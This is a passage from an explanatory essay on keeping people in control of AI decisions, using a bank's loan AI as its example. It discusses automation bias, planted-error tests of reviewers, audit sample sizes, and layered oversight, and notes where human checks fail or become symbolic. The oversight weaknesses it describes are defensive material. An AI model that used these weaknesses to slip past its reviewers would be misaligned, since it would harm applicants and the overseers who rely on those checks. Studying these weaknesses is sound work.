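Links to evidence make checking quicker, but they can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a study of 46 doctors whose accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with an AI's help. When the AI's answer came with a source that supported it, 77 per cent of doctors who had been wrong adopted a correct answer, compared with 34 per cent without such a source. But the share who resisted incorrect advice also fell, from 92 per cent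 without such a source to 35 per cent with one. Answers with good sources may differ from other answers in other ways, so the sources may not have caused the whole change. Still, a link to five months of low income could easily convince a loan officer that the roofer is a bad risk. The screen should also show the months since his recovery, whether or not they support the AI's decision.

Reviewers also need to know how far to trust the AI. In the randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. One group also saw a nudge that combined ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests with a traffic light for each recommendation.

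According to the trial's registration, the light's colour depended on three AI models' average confidence that the recommendation was right. It was green at 100 per cent, orange below that but above ChatGPT's usual accuracy, and red below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.

Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, planted errors had lowered scores by 11.6 points. The nudge therefore looks useful, although the true benefit could be small, and the trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the lights. Other models may also spot planted errors more easily than errors ChatGPT makes by itself, especially as one of the three was GPT-5.1, which had written the recommendations. A green light on a wrong answer could do more harm than showing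 no light.

An accuracy figure can also mislead if it comes from easier cases or an earlier period, as in the heart-sound study. *Counting the Bandages* describes a similar effect in an AI reviewer checking short financial briefs. When the researcher understated the drafts' error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, up from none. The bank should therefore tell officers how often the AI has recently been wrong on the kind of case in front of them.

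### Letting people and AI judge separately

Another way to keep the AI from influencing the officer is not to show its decision at all. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, which works as follows:

1. A person and an AI each decide the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer becomes the decision.
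3. If they disagree, a second person decides between the two answers.

The researchers simulated the procedure with ten existing datasets, which held about 41,800 judgements by 1,229 people on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and reoffending. For each case, they paired people who had judged it without AI and compared the result with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice.

The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall (95 per cent interval 3.73 to 5.27). It needed a second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset.

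The gain came from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, people who saw its advice adopted it 34 per cent of the time, while the second person in the tree sided with the AI 71 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed, people with advice kept their own correct answer 80 per cent of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47 per cent of the time. The tree did better overall because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. It might therefore disappoint a bank that wants a human check mainly to catch the AI's errors.

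A simple calculation shows when the tree is worth using. If people are right with probability h and the AI with probability a, and their errors are unrelated, the tree is right with probability:

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. The tree beats the AI alone if a/(1 − a) is less than (h/(1 − h))². If officers are right 80 per cent of the time, (h/(1 − h))² is 16, so the tree helps only if the AI is less than about 94 per cent accurate. If officers are right 90 per cent of the time, the limit rises to almost 99 per cent.

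In practice the limits will be lower, because people and AI tend to find the same cases hard. The tree also depends on people who can do the task. In a dataset on fake hotel reviews, unaided people were right only 51 per cent of the time, and the tree did worse than some forms of AI advice with explanations.

Berger and colleagues suggest using the most experienced people to settle disagreements, since they would then see only the contested cases. At the bank, a junior officer could decide first, and a senior lender could settle any disagreement with the AI. The senior lender would need to see the original records and not be told which answer came from the AI.

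### Correcting an AI judge's scores

The order of judgements also matters when people supervise an AI judge. The bank might have one AI score the case summaries that another AI writes, and ask officers to correct any scores they disagree with. Laura Dietz, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, warns against this in *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*. Officers see the score before they have formed an opinion, so they are likely to accept it. If the bank then uses the corrected scores as examples to improve the judge, it reinforces the mistakes the officers missed.

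Suppose the judge gives high marks to 100 summaries that leave out why an applicant's income fell, and officers correct 40 of those scores. The other 60 go back to the judge as human-approved examples of good summaries. The bank now has more examples that treat the omission as harmless than as a fault.

Officers can avoid this problem by scoring the summaries before they see the judge's scores, but Dietz points out that the job is still hard. They have to reduce a long text and a complicated set of criteria to one number, and two people may interpret the criteria differently. She also cites research by Shankar and colleagues, who found that people refine their criteria as they grade, partly in response to the outputs they happen to see.

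Dietz prefers to have experts name the information a good answer must contain, then have AI search for it in large numbers of outputs. For the roofer, an experienced lender might list why his income fell, when he returned to work and what he earns now. Officers can check a few of the AI's matches against the text in seconds.

This is a sensible division of labour, but Dietz helps to develop tools of this kind, and the essay includes no experiment comparing the three approaches. The lender's list can be incomplete, so someone at the bank would still need to read some of the summaries in full.

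### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The bank can measure its officers' detection rate by planting wrong decisions among the cases they review and counting how many they correct. The planted cases should look like ordinary ones, and the bank has to make sure none affects a real applicant.

If officers correct 60 of 100 planted errors, their detection rate is about 60 per cent. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or just under ten percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. Halving the margin takes 400 planted errors. If 25 officers share the original 100, the test still measures the arrangement as a whole, but each officer sees only four errors, which is far too few to tell a careful officer from a careless one.

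Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, ran such a test with 12 people who had teaching experience. The participants scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, then saw an AI's scores and reasons and said how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that 34 of its scores were planted errors, only 26 of which the researchers later counted as valid. The participants objected to 44 per cent of the valid planted errors and to 10 per cent of the AI's sound scores. They caught 29 per cent of the errors two points off on the five-point scale and 55 per cent of those four points off.

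The experts could also revise their own scores, and did so about as often after seeing a planted error (21 per cent) as after seeing a sound AI score (17 per cent). Their ability to notice bad advice therefore had little effect on when they changed their minds, so the bank should count the decisions that officers correct rather than the doubts they express.

Dong and colleagues discarded the other eight planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus or would have needed knowledge from outside the video. This makes the test fair, but a planted-error test then measures how well people catch errors they could reasonably find. The AI's own errors may be harder to catch, so the bank should base its planted errors on real mistakes from past audits.

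An officer who overturned every decision would catch all the planted errors, so the bank also has to measure false overrides. This takes more cases because false overrides are rarer. If officers overturn 2 of 100 decisions that experienced lenders have confirmed as correct, the true rate could be anything from about 0.2 to 7 per cent. If they overturn 20 of 1,000, it is probably between 1 and 3 per cent.

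### Auditing a random sample

Auditors can check a random sample of the AI's decisions, and readers can do the same with its case summaries. *Counting the Bandages* explains that showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below q takes about 3/q checks, none of which finds an error. A limit of 1 per cent therefore requires about 300 checks, and a limit of 0.1 per cent about 3,000.

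This assumes that auditors notice every error. If they catch only 60 per cent, as the officers do, 300 clean results support a limit of about 1.7 per cent, and the bank would need 500 to support a limit of 1 per cent. Auditors should therefore have access to information outside the file and much more than three minutes per case. The food-benefit audits used in Chohlas-Wood's simulation are a good model. Every month, state auditors draw a random sample of households, go through each file again, interview the recipients and collect new information, so they can discover a second job that the applicant never mentioned.

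A sample can also easily miss a rare but serious harm. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, and one of them approves a loan that will cause a family to lose its home. A random sample of 300 of that day's decisions has a 3 per cent chance of including it. To be 95 per cent confident that such cases make up less than one decision in 10,000, auditors would need to check about 30,000 decisions and find no such case, which would take 15,000 hours at half an hour per decision.

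Random samples also contain few people from small groups. If self-employed builders make up 1 per cent of applicants, a sample of 300 will include about three of them, so the auditors could easily miss a fault that affects only this group. The bank needs a separate sample for any group it has reason to worry about.

### Reviewing everything, selected cases or a sample

The results of these tests show which arrangement suits the bank. Suppose, as in the earlier example of selective review, that 150 of the AI's 200 daily errors are among the 1,000 cases where it is least certain. Officers catch 60 per cent of the errors they review and overturn 2 per cent of correct decisions. Auditors check 300 decisions a week, spending half an hour on each.

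| Arrangement | Staff hours a day | Wrong decisions a day | What the bank gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 10,000 | 500 | 276 | Staff time, and accuracy |
| Review the 1,000 least certain | 50 | 127 | Any chance to catch the 50 errors in the other 9,000 |
| Audit a weekly sample of 300 | 30 | 200, until someone fixes the fault | Correction before decisions take effect, and most rare harms |

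Reviewing everything is the worst choice here, even before counting its cost, because officers fix 120 of the AI's errors but overturn 196 correct decisions. Their detection rate is uncertain, but full review would still be the worst choice if they caught 70 per cent of errors, as 256 decisions would be wrong. Full review would leave fewer errors than selective review only if officers overturned fewer than about one in 300 correct decisions.

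The choice also depends on whether the AI's uncertainty identifies most of its errors. To find out, the bank has to draw part of its audit sample from the 9,000 applications that no officer sees, because an audit of only the reviewed cases can't show which errors the selection misses.

Error counts don't show which errors are most serious, so the bank could also require an officer to approve every loan secured on a home, however confident the AI is. If there are 200 such loans a day and each takes 15 minutes, this adds 50 hours a day. With selective review and the audits, the total is 130 hours a day, about a quarter of the time it would take to spend three minutes on every case.

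The same tests can show when review is no longer worthwhile. In the model in *Counting the Bandages*, this happens when the error rate falls below κ/(c − R), where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there, c is the loss from missing it and R is the time needed to repair it, all in minutes. If these are 5, 600 and 10, the threshold is about 0.85 per cent, and it takes 352 clean audits to confirm that the AI's error rate is below that. The bank would then have evidence from its own cases for removing the check, instead of relying on the supplier's test results. It would still have to respect any legal right to a human decision.

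### Who watches the whole

Someone has to read the audits, notice when officers start approving everything, and have the power to change the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into three layers.

In real-time oversight, people monitor individual outputs and step in before an output causes harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people work with it. A developer might notice that the AI's accuracy is drifting and retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer might use patients' reports to demand that the developer retrain the model.

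The loan officer belongs to the real-time layer. A systemic team at the bank would compare refusal rates for different kinds of applicant, track overrides and run the planted-error tests. A compliance officer would ensure that refused applicants get the explanations and human reviews they are legally entitled to, and could order the bank to stop using the AI for some loans.

The layers depend on information from one another. An officer who approves the roofer's loan corrects one decision. If the officer also records why, and the systemic team finds 40 similar overrides that month, the bank can correct how the AI treats temporary falls in income, which would also help applicants whose cases no officer reviewed. Gaube and colleagues give a medical example in which a radiologist reports a pattern of false alarms and a governance committee restricts the AI to certain patients.

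More layers of oversight do not always mean more control. The researchers worked through a hiring example and found that two people with formal oversight duties might each leave a problem to the other. They therefore recommend writing down what each person monitors, what should prompt them to act and what they are allowed to do. For instance, a loan officer might have to report any group of applicants who seem to have been wrongly refused, and the head of lending might have to respond within two days.

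The framework came out of a seminar of specialists in 2025, and its authors applied it on paper to four fields, including air traffic control and insulin delivery. They report that it exposed gaps in responsibility, but they did not test whether organisations that use it cause less harm. Its main advantage over a single reviewer is that somebody has the job of looking for faults that no individual case reveals.

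### When no human check can work

Some checks will fail however well an organisation arranges them. The reviewer may have too little time, as the Patriot crew did, or may be unable to tell good outputs from bad ones even with time and evidence. The facts that would reveal an error may be unavailable, or the harm may occur before anyone can act. Gaube and colleagues think real-time oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact, because the resulting behaviour is hard to interpret. They warn that oversight may then become symbolic and the overseers may become scapegoats.

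A bank can find out whether it is in this position by setting a limit in advance. Suppose it will accept no more than 100 wrong decisions a day. Selective review leaves 127, of which 50 are in cases that officers never see and 17 are false overrides. To meet the limit, officers may miss no more than 33 of the 150 errors they review, so they must catch at least 78 per cent. They would have to catch about 87 of 100 planted errors before the bank could be reasonably sure that they meet that rate.

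The bank can try giving officers ten minutes per case instead of three, showing them better evidence or using more experienced staff, and then repeat the test. If the officers still catch only 60 of 100, the bank should stop relying on them to make the system safe.

The bank could then limit the AI to approving small loans by itself, and leave every refusal and every mortgage to an officer who decides without the AI's advice. If officers had to decide 3,000 applications a day and each took 20 minutes, the bank would need 1,000 staff hours a day. That may be too expensive, but the bank would at least know what proper human decisions cost.

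Changing the system may be cheaper than having people check its decisions. If the AI keeps misreading temporary falls in income, its developers can correct that fault, or the application form can include a question about such falls. A short delay before a refusal becomes final would give applicants time to supply missing facts. In other fields, software can sometimes do the checking, as with machine-checked proofs.

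If none of this brings the number of wrong decisions below the limit, the bank should not use the AI for those loans. The same reasoning applies more strongly where an error could kill someone before anyone had time to stop it. Requiring a person to press "approve" in such cases changes who is blamed but does not make the system safe enough to use.
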